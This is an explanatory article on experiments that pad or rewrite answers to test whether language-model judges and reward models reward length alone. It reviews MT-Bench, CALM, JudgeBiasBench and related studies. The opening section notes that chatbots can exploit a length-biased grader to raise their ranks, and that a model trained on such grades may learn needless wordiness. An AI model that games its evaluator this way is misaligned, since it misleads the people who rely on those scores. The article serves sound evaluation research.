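# Padding and rewriting experiments for detecting verbosity bias in language-model judges

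## What a padding experiment is meant to show

A padding experiment tests whether a language model that grades answers gives credit for length alone. The experimenter lengthens an answer while trying to add no information, then checks whether the grade changes. Language models now do much of the grading that paid human raters used to do, including comparing chatbots, ranking them on leaderboards and providing the feedback used to train newer models. If a grader rewards length itself, a developer can raise a chatbot's rank by prompting it to be wordy, and a chatbot trained on those grades may learn to write far more than its readers need.

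### Judges and reward models

A judge is a language model prompted in plain language to score an answer or choose the better of two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes both forms and gives the instructions for each. It also introduces MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions for testing chatbots. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives instructions, the user's question and two answers labelled A and B, then writes a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie. In single-answer grading, it receives one answer and returns a score from 1 to 10. Other benchmarks use finer scales. Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, has its judge choose from five verdicts, ranging from A being significantly better, through a tie, to B being significantly better. Yorke (2026) reprints these instructions in *Behind Aggregate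 Scores*.

Pairwise comparison requires many judgments when there are many chatbots, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of chatbots. Single scores require fewer judgments, but they can miss small differences between answers and tend to shift when the judge model changes. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4 and still not choose the first when it sees them side by side. A padding experiment on a judge's scores therefore does not establish how the same judge behaves with pairs. Pairwise verdicts can also depend on which answer comes first, so experimenters usually ask twice with the order reversed and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Otherwise, a preference for the answer in position A could be mistaken for a preference for length.

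A reward model is a model trained to give an answer a single number standing for human preference. Developers usually build one by further training a language model, but at grading time nobody instructs it. It receives a prompt and an answer and returns the number, with no explanation. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, set out the usual training. Human raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose one, and training then minimises the average of

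−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ),

where r is the model's number for an answer and σ is a function that squeezes any difference into the range between 0 and 1. The penalty is large when the rejected answer has the higher number and shrinks as the chosen answer pulls ahead. Only the difference enters the formula, so a reward of 3.2 means nothing until one compares it with the reward for another answer.

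For padding experiments, the practical difference between a prompted judge and a reward model is the source of their criteria. At least some of a prompted judge's criteria are in its instructions, where an experimenter can read and change them. A reward model learns its criteria from raters' choices. If the raters mostly chose longer answers, for good reasons or bad, the model may have learned to use length as a cue, and an experimenter can't discover this by reading instructions.

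### Why counting wins is not enough

Verbosity bias is a judge's preference for a longer answer that is no better than the shorter one. Zheng and colleagues include cases where the longer answer is less clear or less accurate, while Saito and colleagues describe a preference between answers of the same quality. Under both definitions, the preference is a bias only if the longer answer is no better, and calling an answer "verbose" does not establish that. Under the annotation guide in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human preference data, raters mark an answer as verbose whether its length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail", and a judge may be right to prefer an answer with such detail.

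This is why a record of answer lengths and wins cannot establish verbosity bias. For example, two hypothetical judges, P and Q, compare the same 100 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair is longer, and the pairs are sorted by what the longer answer contains.

| The longer answer contains | Pairs | Wins for the longer answer, judge P | Wins for the longer answer, judge Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| more correct and relevant points | 60 | 54 | 42 |
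| the same points | 30 | 15 | 21 |
| fewer correct and relevant points | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| All pairs | 100 | 70 | 70 |

Judges P and Q both choose the longer answer 70 times in 100. Judge P does so because longer answers in this collection usually make more points. When two answers make the same points, it chooses the longer one half the time. Judge Q chooses the longer answer 70% of the time whatever it contains. A researcher who has only the lengths and the verdicts cannot tell the two judges apart.

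*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) calls length a surface factor and splits an answer's quality into desirability (correctness, consistency, freedom from abuse), which does not depend on length, and the amount of information, which does. Saito and colleagues similarly caution that, in their own test, a judge's preference for the longer of two naturally written answers does not show bias, because the longer answer may be more helpful.

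Collecting more pairs does not help. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) make this point about any property of an answer in *RATE*, a paper on measuring what reward models respond to. Suppose a researcher subtracts the average reward of the short answers in a dataset from the average reward of the long ones. If the long answers also have better formatting or fewer typos, the difference will also reflect those properties, however large the dataset is. The researcher could even find a large "effect of length" in a model that does not respond to length at all.

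Using only the middle row of the table requires someone to decide which answers are equally good, and for open-ended questions this has to be done by hand. Even then, two answers that make the same points may differ in tone, order and layout.

### The ideal comparison and its approximations

A pair of answers that differed only in length, with the same claims, mistakes, tone and layout, would show whether length itself affects a judge's scores. Any consistent difference in their scores would have to come from length. Experimenters never have such a pair, because each answer reaches them at one length and the version that differs only in length was never written. Medical researchers have the same problem, since they cannot observe how a patient who took a drug would have done without it.

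The quantity that the ideal pairs would reveal is the treatment effect of length: the average change in score if only length changed and all else stayed fixed. If R is the score that a judge or reward model gives, the effect is

the average of R(long version) − R(short version),

where both versions answer the same prompt and the average runs over many prompts. Say a reward model gives three short answers 2.0, 3.5 and 1.0, and gives their ideal long versions 2.6, 3.3 and 1.5. The differences are +0.6, −0.2 and +0.5, and the treatment effect is +0.3. The subtraction happens inside each pair, before any averaging, and so whatever the two versions share drops out. For a judge that chooses between answers, the counterpart is how much more often it picks the long version than the short one. An effect of zero is a statement about the average only; a judge that adds a point for length on half the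 prompts and takes one off on the other half would also score zero.

Strictly, length can't be changed by itself. An editor can correct the typos in an answer and touch nothing else, but lengthening it means adding words that repeat a point, restate it, link it to the next one or add something new. Reber and colleagues accept a similar imprecision for every property they study, and the wording of their rewriting instruction determines which property the experiment tests. Two experiments that lengthen answers in different ways may therefore measure somewhat different things, even if both results are reported as an effect of length. Padding also starts with answers that were written short, and the effect of lengthening those may differ from the effect of length among answers that were long from the start.

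An experimenter who cannot get the ideal pair approximates it by editing a real answer and treating the edited text as the missing version. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) require the edit to preserve the answer's correctness and, as far as possible, its meaning. They also require it to change the answer noticeably, because otherwise no bias could show. These requirements are hard to meet together, since a bigger edit is more likely to alter the answer's correctness or meaning.

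*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what a judge's preference would be if both answers had the same length, without editing either answer. It fits a regression, a type of statistical model, to verdicts the judge has already given. The regression has terms for the chatbot, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and setting the length term to zero gives a corrected win rate. This is an easy way to correct a leaderboard, but it gives weaker evidence of verbosity bias than a padding experiment does. The regression has no term for what a particular answer contains, so if a judge prefers a longer answer for its additional points, the regression can attribute that preference to length. Padding experiments create new text so that they can change the length while keeping the content the same.

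### Two standards for a correct verdict

Even if padding makes an answer longer without changing its content at all, it is not obvious which verdict is correct. Researchers have taken two positions on this, sometimes in the same paper.

Under the tie standard, the grade should not change because nothing of substance has changed. Saito and colleagues say that earlier padding tests relied on this standard by assuming that lengthening a text would have "no effect on a true evaluator". Ye and colleagues consider a judge unbiased when its verdict is the same before and after the edit. For judges that give scores, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) require in *Inside the Unfair Judge* that a change preserving an answer's facts and logic leave the expected score unchanged. Comparing expected scores makes sense because a judge can score the same text differently on two occasions. The pairwise instructions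 for MT-Bench fit the tie standard because they forbid the judge to let length influence its evaluation.

Under the brevity standard, the shorter answer should win because padding takes up the reader's time and adds nothing. *BabelJudge* (2026), a test of judges across several languages, treats an answer padded with repeated sentences as "strictly worse" than the original. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) counts giving the minimum sufficient information, without redundant text, as part of an assistant's quality, but tests only prompts for which a brief answer is ideal. The Arena-Hard instructions that Yorke reprints list concision as a criterion, explained as "not verbose or excessive".

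How many failures a judge commits depends heavily on the choice. Imagine 100 comparisons between an original answer and its padded version:

| Verdict | Comparisons | Under the tie standard | Under the brevity standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded answer wins | 20 | failure | failure |
| Tie | 50 | correct | failure |
| Original answer wins | 30 | failure | correct |
| Failures in all | | 50 | 70 |

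The same hundred verdicts give a failure rate of 50% or 70%, depending on the standard. Many experimenters count only the 20 wins for the padded answer, as Zheng and colleagues do in their test with repeated lists. *BabelJudge* likewise treats verbosity bias as a preference for the padded answer. This count is cautious because those 20 verdicts are failures under both standards, but it cannot detect a judge that penalizes length too heavily.

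A paper can switch between these standards without acknowledging it. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) treats a tie as the expected verdict when computing a bias score, but elsewhere says that a judge sensitive to quality would either tie or "weakly favor" the unpadded answer. A slight preference for the shorter answer therefore counts as a deviation in the score, even though the other passage treats it as good judgement. Zheng and colleagues print an example in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, chose the shorter answer, citing the other's redundancy. They present this as a success, although their instructions told the judge to disregard length and allowed a tie.

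A judge is best assessed against the instructions it received. If they tell it to ignore length, it should call a tie between an answer and a perfectly padded version of it. If they ask for concision, it should prefer the original. The right verdict can still be unclear, because the MT-Bench instructions tell the judge to ignore length but also to reward depth and level of detail. A reward model receives no instructions, so it has to be assessed against the preferences of the people it is meant to represent. Saito and colleagues apply this standard to prompted judges as well, comparing their choices with human choices on the same pairs. A judge that favors long answers as much as its human raters do will pass this test. That is reasonable if the judge is meant to stand in for those raters, but much less so if it is meant to measure quality.

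The treatment effect should be exactly zero under the tie standard and negative under the brevity standard. How negative is unspecified, because nobody has fixed how many points a judge should deduct for a wasted paragraph. A clearly positive effect is a fault in the judge under either standard.

Some experimenters, including Ye and colleagues, start with two answers of different quality and pad only the worse one. The two standards then agree, because the better answer should win both before and after the padding, whether padding is neutral or harmful. A verdict that switches to the padded answer is therefore a failure. This design can miss a weak bias, because a verdict switches only if the judge's preference for length outweighs the whole gap in quality.

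All of this assumes that the padding adds no content, and experimenters try to produce such padding in three main ways. The first is to repeat parts of the answer, word for word or in paraphrase. The second is to have a language model add filler sentences. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), for example, instructs the model to add redundant phrasing and restated examples but no new facts or arguments. The third is to have a language model rewrite the whole answer at greater length. The result reads more naturally than an answer with inserted text, but the model may also change other things, such as tone or grammar.

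## Making an answer longer by repeating it

An experimenter who lengthens an answer by repeating its content can be fairly confident that the longer version contains nothing new. The added text can repeat one sentence, a list or the whole answer. Its wording affects the result, because an exact copy looks like a malfunction, while a paraphrase can look like further explanation.

### The repetitive-list test

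Zheng and colleagues took 23 chatbot answers to MT-Bench questions, each containing a numbered list, and asked GPT-4 to rephrase the list without adding new information. They added the rephrased items to the start of the original list and left the rest of the answer unchanged. A list of five items became a list of ten, with every point made twice. The judge compared the lengthened answer with the original and failed if it preferred the lengthened one. A tie counted as a pass.

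The printed example is an answer about the central dogma of molecular biology, the principle that genetic information passes from DNA to RNA to proteins. The original lists two processes, transcription and translation. The padded version lists four, adding about 25 words to an answer of about 115. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, both chose the padded version. GPT-3.5 called the padded answer's explanation "more comprehensive". Claude-v1 gave the padded answer credit for mentioning who coined the term, although the original contains the same sentence. GPT-4 identified the redundancy and chose the original.

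Zheng and colleagues report failure rates, and multiplying these by the 23 answers gives the counts below. The Wilson intervals show the range of underlying failure rates that are plausible given such a small sample.

| Judge, 2023 | Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 21 of 23 | 91.3% | 73–98% |
| GPT-3.5 | 21 of 23 | 91.3% | 73–98% |
| GPT-4 | 2 of 23 | 8.7% | 2–27% |

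The gap between GPT-4 and the other two judges is far too large to be due to chance. All three saw the same answers, so Claude-v1 must have failed on at least 19 that GPT-4 passed. GPT-4's own failure rate is much less certain. It failed on two of 23 answers, so its underlying rate could be one in fifty or one in four, and that difference would matter to anyone using it to rank chatbots.

As a check, Zheng and colleagues also gave the judges identical answers, and the judges always called a tie. This rules out a judge that always picks a winner, but position can still decide the verdict when the wording differs. In a separate test, the researchers gave each judge two similar answers written by GPT-3.5 and swapped their order. Claude-v1 favored whichever answer came first in 75% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 50% and GPT-4 in 30%.

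This makes the order of the answers in the list test important, but Zheng and colleagues do not state it. In the printed example, the padded answer comes first. If it always did, some of Claude-v1's 21 failures may be due to its preference for the first position. If a failure instead required the judge to prefer the padded answer in both orders, 21 failures would be very strong evidence of verbosity bias, because Claude-v1 gave the same verdict in both orders for only 24% of the similar pairs.

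### What a rephrased list changes besides length

In the printed example, each added item has the word "rephrased" in its heading, starting with "Transcription rephrased" and "Translation rephrased". A judge could detect the repetition from these headings, with little need to compare the items' meaning. If many of the 23 answers contained this label, the test was easier than it would be with natural paraphrases. GPT-4's low failure rate would then be less impressive, and the other two judges' failures would be more serious.

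Doubling a list can also make an answer slightly wrong. In the padded example, the list of processes involved in the central dogma has four numbered items, but there are only two processes. If a judge gives the answer a lower score, the wrong count could be the reason. Repeating a list of tips would do no harm, but if the list gave steps to follow in order, a reader might carry out each one twice.

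GPT-4 both rephrased the lists and served as one of the judges, which could have raised or lowered its 8.7% failure rate or had no net effect. It may recognize its own paraphrases as restatements more easily, which would lower the rate. Judges may also favor text in their own style, which would raise the rate, since only the padded answer was sure to contain GPT-4's rephrasing. GPT-4's failure rate on lists rephrased by Claude-v1 or by a person could therefore be higher or lower. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 did not judge their own rephrasing, but their results still depend on GPT-4 as the only rewriter.

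Repeating the test with a second rewriter would show how much the choice of rewriter matters. Another control would replace the original list with the rephrased one instead of adding to it, so that the two answers make the same points at about the same length. If a judge still rated the rephrased list higher, part of its apparent length bias would be a bias toward the rewriter's wording.

In their explanations, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 both described the padded answer as more detailed, although a judge's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. The MT-Bench instructions reward detail, and the two judges seem to have counted a restated point as an additional detail. Failing to recognize repetition is different from preferring long text as such. A judge with this weakness might do well against obviously empty padding but badly against padding that looks informative.

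All three judges are now obsolete. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured verbosity bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench. The largest value was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini, and 17 of the judges were below 0.005. The measure follows the approach of Dubois and colleagues, which uses differences in length, so these values can't be compared directly with the share of padded lists that a judge prefers. The study used a single set of pairwise instructions, and it cautions against concluding that verbosity bias has disappeared under other instructions or tasks. Newer judges may well do better on repeated lists too, but that has to be tested directly.

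### Copying the whole answer

Hu and colleagues used a cruder form of repetition, copying each answer three times. The answers were GPT-4's responses to the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares each chatbot's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. The November 2023 preview of GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and also served as the judge. It had to choose one answer in each pair, and it chose the tripled answer less than half the time, whereas a judge unaffected by the copying would have chosen it about half the time.

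The copying cannot have introduced new facts or a different writing style. GPT-4's double role as author and judge also matters less here than in the list test, because both answers being compared contain GPT-4's own wording. But an answer that starts over twice looks broken, and Hu and colleagues attribute the low win rate to damaged consistency. The judge may have penalized what looked like a fault in the chatbot, and could still reward length in answers that read normally.

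When Hu and colleagues used Llama3-70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, as the judge, the results agreed with those from GPT-4. With the much smaller Llama3-8B, the copied answers had a significantly higher win rate. Hu and colleagues conclude that length bias affects weaker models more. The two Llama models come from the same family and differ mainly in size, so comparing them is more informative than comparing unrelated models, but they are only one pair.

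Exact copying needs no rewriter, so an experimenter can apply it by a fixed rule in any language. The multilingual benchmark that counts a padded answer as strictly worse than its original takes a high-quality reference answer and appends sentences the answer already contains. Because the experimenters made one answer worse on purpose, they know which should win and need no human ratings. The benchmark's 2026 results cover English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili and use one judge, a compressed version of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The judge's overall accuracy was 83.5% in Hindi and 66.0% in Swahili, but these figures do not isolate the effect of repeated sentences. That effect would be hard to isolate in Swahili, where only 48% of the judge's verdicts stayed the same when the two answers changed places. A single Swahili verdict for the padded answer would therefore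 be weak evidence of how length affects the judge.

### Desirability and information mass

Hu and colleagues ran the copying test as part of a larger argument about why longer answers win. They treat the quality a judge sees in an answer as proportional to the sum of its two parts, desirability and the amount of information, which they call information mass:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

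Desirability here means the probability that the judge will accept an answer. Under this account, repeating an answer's text lowers its desirability without changing its information mass, so the repeated version should lose to the original. A longer answer that contains more information should win if its desirability is no lower.

To vary desirability, the researchers prompted GPT-4 to write answers that were biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or verbose, while keeping the information mass close to that of ordinary answers. All five kinds won far less than half their comparisons. The prompt for the "Verbose" answers asked for trivia, unrelated details and anecdotes that strayed from the topic, so these answers added irrelevant claims instead of preserving the content. Their low win rate therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 resists padding. A judge could reject every one of them for failing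 to answer the question and still prefer a padded answer that stays on the subject.

To vary information mass, Hu and colleagues compared ordinary answers ("Origin") with "Concise" answers limited to the most important points and "Detailed" answers covering all relevant aspects. The judge ranked Detailed first, then Origin, then Concise. Hu and colleagues also asked 25 people who work with language models to make the same comparisons.

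| Answers by GPT-4 | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | Win rate, human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% |
| Origin (the reference) | 50% | 50% |
| Concise | 16.0% | 10.8% |

This order is not evidence of verbosity bias, since the detailed answers were supposed to contain more content. The win rate rises from the concise to the detailed answers by 49.9 percentage points with GPT-4 as judge and by 50.8 points with human raters, so GPT-4 gave no more credit for the extra length and content combined than the raters did. The comparison cannot rule out that the raters share a bias towards length.

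Each of ten reward models also gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. Hu and colleagues describe this as length bias, but the same objection applies because the answers differ in coverage as well as length.

### Whether entropy measures information

The argument depends on measuring information separately from length. Hu and colleagues use a quantity they call conditional entropy and cite *Diff-eRank* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2024) for the method. *Diff-eRank* compared trained language models with untrained ones to measure how far training removes redundancy from their internal representations, not to count the facts in an answer.

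The calculation starts from the fact that a language model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. Wei and colleagues subtract the average arrow from each one and scale the results to the same length. They then work out how the arrows spread over a set of independent directions. If λ₁ is the share of the spread along the first direction, λ₂ the share along the second, and so on, the shares add up to 1 and the entropy is

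H = −(λ₁ log λ₁ + λ₂ log λ₂ + … + λ_d log λ_d).

The entropy is high when the tokens point in many directions and low when they cluster along a few. With only two directions, for example, shares of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, and shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. *Layer by Layer* (2025) applies the same kind of entropy to the tokens of a single prompt and describes it as a measure of how widely they spread, where higher values mean more diverse and less redundant features.

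For exact copies, this behaves roughly as Hu and colleagues need. If every arrow appeared three times instead of once, the average arrow, the shares and the entropy would all stay the same. In a real model the match may not be perfect, because a word's representation depends on the text before it, and the second copy of an answer follows the first.

Paraphrases are a bigger problem. "Translation makes proteins from RNA" and "RNA serves as the template for protein synthesis" make much the same point, but their tokens have different vectors, so adding the second sentence to the first can raise the entropy without telling the reader anything new. A test that used entropy to check that padding added no information could therefore wrongly report that it did. Entropy also does not measure truth, and changing a correct date to a wrong one might barely change it. The formula that Wei and colleagues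 give does not depend on the question, so an irrelevant answer can score well. Hu and colleagues treat truth and relevance as part of desirability, which is consistent, but it means that information mass does not measure how much a reader learns.

Another set of their results shows that entropy and preference are only loosely connected. They told GPT-4 to answer the AlpacaEval instructions in five different length ranges and compared these answers with its ordinary ones, which average 364 words.

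| Requested length, in words | Average length | Average entropy | Win rate against ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

Entropy rises all the way down the table, but the win rate falls in the last row. Hu and colleagues explain the fall by a loss of desirability in very long answers, such as reduced consistency. This may be right, but they have no measure of desirability apart from the judge's choices. They could therefore explain almost any result by attributing a rise in the win rate to information mass and a fall to desirability. The experiments support the claim that judges respond to what an answer contains as well as to its length, but they do not show that information mass accounts for the whole effect of length.

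### Exact copies compared with paraphrases

Researchers tested exact repetition on automatic graders before prompted judges were common. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) describes a test that repeats the last four words of a good text several times at its end. Several metrics gave the repetitive version a better score. These metrics grade a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, and each repetition makes the next one easier to predict. In an example ending with "hard to miss", the model assigned the phrase a higher probability each time it was repeated. A prompted judge does not grade by probability, so its failures with repeated text need a different explanation.

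Zheng and colleagues used paraphrases and Hu and colleagues used exact copies, but their results do not show which kind of repetition is more persuasive, because the tests also differ in the judges, the amount of added text, its place in the answer and whether the judge could call a tie. A direct comparison would pad the same answers both ways, with the same amount of text in the same place, and give both versions to the same judge.

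Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, made a similar comparison in a different task. They showed four judges one or more news reports that stated a claim about an invented person, then asked whether the claim was true. Because the people were invented, the judges had little evidence besides the reports. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each judge accepted.

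| Judge | One report | Three identical reports, three outlets | Three differently worded reports, three outlets | Three identical reports, one outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 0% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 61% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's larger model, responded more to rewording than to copying. It rejected 19 claims when the reports were identical but accepted them when the reports were worded differently, and no claims showed the reverse pattern. Llama 3.2, the smallest judge, responded more to copying. For phi4 the difference was not significant, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after a single report. These results don't support a general rule about which form of repetition is more persuasive, but a judge that discounts exact copies may still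 be swayed by the same claim in new words, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was.

Checking news differs from comparing answers because three outlets reporting the same thing may have gathered their information separately, and if so, their agreement is evidence. An answer that repeats itself is still only one source. The last column of the table is the closest match to such an answer, and there Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted no more claims than after a single report, while phi4 still accepted many more. Metales and colleagues did not test one outlet repeating a claim in different wordings, which would have been the closest match to a paraphrased list.

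Metales and colleagues also measured how much easier exact copies are to detect than rewrites. They tested a program that looks only for overlapping runs of words. It matched 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals. When three language models each rewrote 200 articles, keeping the facts, the program matched none of the rewrites.

An ordinary script can therefore detect an answer pasted three times, so a judge that does the same has shown very little skill. A judge that rewards exact copies, as Llama3-8B did, probably can't be trusted with subtler padding. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because chatbots more often pad their answers by restating the question, explaining a point twice in different words or closing with a summary, and such text may contain no repeated phrase for the judge to notice.

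## Adding filler sentences with a language model

Experimenters have a language model write the extra sentences when they want padding that reads like ordinary prose. Ye and colleagues do this in CALM, a set of automated tests for 12 biases in judges. They prompt the model to lengthen an answer with sentences and phrases that are "relevant to the topic but semantically redundant", without introducing new information, changing the style or going beyond the scope of the original answer.

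These instructions are harder to follow than they look, because most fluent sentences about a topic convey information. In the invented example below, the rewriter has added four sentences to a two-sentence answer about why ice floats on water.

| Expanded answer | Origin of the sentence | New information? |
|---|---|---|
| Ice is less dense than liquid water, so it floats. | original | |
| It is this lower density that keeps the ice at the surface. | added | no |
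| In other words, a block of ice weighs less than the same volume of liquid water. | added | for some readers |
| Water molecules move farther apart as they freeze. | original | |
| Freezing therefore leaves more space between the molecules than there was before. | added | no |
| Hydrogen bonds hold the molecules in this open arrangement. | added | yes |

An experimenter could easily miss the sentence about hydrogen bonds, because it is true, relevant and in the same style as the rest. A judge would be right to give credit for it, but the experiment would count this as bias. The sentence about weight and volume is harder to classify. It follows from the meaning of "dense", so it adds no fact, but it helps a reader who does not know the word. The same difficulty arises when a rewriter adds a check to a mathematical answer, since the check leaves the conclusion unchanged but gives the reader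 a reason to trust it.

### The CALM verbosity test

Ye and colleagues used 500 questions, 300 in mathematics and 200 in science. They chose questions with factual answers so they could change an answer's presentation without affecting its quality. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo received the official answer and wrote two versions of about equal length, one better and one worse. Both had to be correct and complete, but the worse one had to be less clear, less coherent and less satisfying to the user. GPT-4-Turbo then lengthened the worse answer and left the better one unchanged.

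The judge must choose one of the two answers. Its instructions are to ignore length and to write a short explanation before the verdict. A switch to the padded answer counts as a failure.

That rule can wrongly penalize a judge. Both answers are correct, so they differ mainly in clarity and coherence, and restating an unclear point can make it clearer. A judge that switches to the padded answer may sometimes do so because the padding improved it.

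### Robustness rate and consistency rate

A judge can also change its verdict when nobody has altered the answers. Ye and colleagues ran their judges at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes a model's output partly random. They therefore collected three verdicts on each pair: y for the original pair, y′ for the same pair again, and ŷ for the pair with the padded answer. With N pairs, the two rates are

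robustness rate = (number of pairs in which ŷ = y) / N

consistency rate = (number of pairs in which y′ = y) / N.

The gap between them estimates how many verdicts changed because of the padding and would not have changed anyway.

| Judge, 2024 | Robustness rate | Consistency rate | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.977 | 0.998 | 2.1 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.952 | 0.999 | 4.7 |
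| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.915 | 0.990 | 7.5 |
| GLM-4 | 0.887 | 0.970 | 8.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.900 | 0.998 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2 (72B) | 0.884 | 0.994 | 11.0 |

Qwen2 changed its verdict on 58 of the 500 pairs after the padding, and on 3 when it judged the same pair again without padding. The robustness rate includes all 58 changes, so it overstates the padding's effect. Subtracting the changes that occur without padding corrects for this. The correction is largest for GLM-4, which changed 11.3% of its verdicts after the padding and 3.0% without it. The subtraction is approximate because randomness and padding can push the same verdict in opposite directions, but the error is small when consistency rates are this high.

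It would matter much more on other data. CALM also includes a set of answer pairs that developers use to train chatbots on human preferences. GPT-4-Turbo had a consistency rate of only 0.856 on these pairs. A padding test on the same pairs could produce a robustness rate of 0.86 for a judge that padding did not affect.

GPT-4o and Claude-3.5 clearly resisted the padding better than Qwen2. The other four judges' results are too close to rank with 500 pairs. GPT-4-Turbo wrote both the answers and the padding, but this gave it no obvious advantage as a judge.

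### Why judges can look more resistant than they are

The robustness rate counts every changed verdict, in either direction. Suppose two judges each choose the better answer in 90 of 100 original pairs. One is biased toward padding and might switch to the padded answer in 8 of those 90 pairs, while the other is biased against it and might switch away from the padded answer in 8 of the remaining 10. Both would have a robustness rate of 0.92.

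CALM's verbosity test pads only the worse answers, so it is also much less likely to reveal a judge that penalizes padding than one that favors it. If the judge already rejects the worse answer, penalizing its padding leaves the verdict unchanged. CALM's test of emotional tone shows how misleading this can be. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answers in a sad tone, GPT-4o kept only 34.3% of its verdicts. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the worse answers that way instead, GPT-4o kept 98.3%. GPT-4o plainly penalizes a sad tone, but an experimenter who had edited only the worse answers would have concluded that tone hardly mattered. High robustness rates in the verbosity test could likewise come from judges that are unaffected by padding or from judges that penalize it.

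Ye and colleagues varied the length of the padded answer relative to the original and found that robustness rates fell as answers grew longer without getting better. Some judges began to disfavor very wordy answers, while others increasingly preferred them. A robustness rate therefore applies to a particular amount of padding. The CALM prompt sets no target length, so experimenters who use it with different rewriters may be testing different amounts.

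The gap in quality between the two answers can also hide a weak bias. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is why biases had less effect on their mathematics and science pairs than on their preference pairs. Their results cannot show whether this is the reason, because they tested different biases on the two sets and ran the verbosity test only on mathematics and science.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) builds on CALM's method and provides better evidence. It used pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark in which the better answer is known, and had a language model lengthen the worse one. The judge was Qwen 3 4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. Its consistency, which corresponds to the robustness rate here, was 88.3% in the benchmark's Reasoning category but only 59.5% in Chat Hard, where the two answers often differ subtly.

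The much lower figure for padding in Chat Hard seems to reflect the padding itself, which had more influence where the answers were closer in quality, rather than Qwen 3 4B being less steady on those pairs in general. In another test, Jayarao and colleagues told the judge something irrelevant about one of the assistants, such as that it volunteers at an animal shelter, and the judge kept about 84% of its verdicts in both categories.

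### Tests with known directions

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* that CALM compares a judge only with itself, so it cannot distinguish a biased verdict from one that was wrong to begin with. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs of answers in which human raters had marked the better one. For the length test, they took 500 such pairs from the HelpSteer3 collection. Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash made the better answer in each pair less wordy and the worse one wordier, whereas Soumik tests expansion and truncation separately. A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, then judged the rewritten pairs, and the researchers kept only those on which it agreed with the human raters.

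This left 291 pairs, the fewest for any of the 12 biases in the benchmark. The discarded pairs may include many in which the rewriting changed which answer was better. They may also include pairs in which the extra length misled Gemini-2.5-Pro, and removing those would make the test easier for other judges.

Zhou and colleagues report the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewriting. Every such reversal favors the wordier answer, so this measure, unlike the robustness rate, shows the direction of the change. The table gives the length results for 10 of their 18 judges and reward models, which date from 2023 to 2025.

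| Model | Type | Correct on the original pairs | Correct verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | prompted judge | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | prompted judge | 84.9% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | prompted judge | 86.9% | 22.5% |
| o4-mini | prompted judge | 89.0% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | prompted judge | 72.5% | 41.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | prompted judge | 66.3% | 66.0% |
| Auto-J-13B | judge with extra training for judging | 73.5% | 73.8% |
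| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | reward model | 85.2% | 12.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | reward model | 84.2% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | reward model | 84.5% | 38.2% |

A judge that picked at random between the rewritten answers would reverse about half of its correct verdicts. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Auto-J-13B reversed more than that, so they must have favored the wordier answers. In CALM, GPT-3.5-Turbo had changed only 10% of its verdicts. The two measures differ, but a gap this large suggests that CALM's pairs were easy to judge even with padding, because one answer had been made worse on purpose. JudgeBiasBench's treatment is also stronger because it changes the length of both answers.

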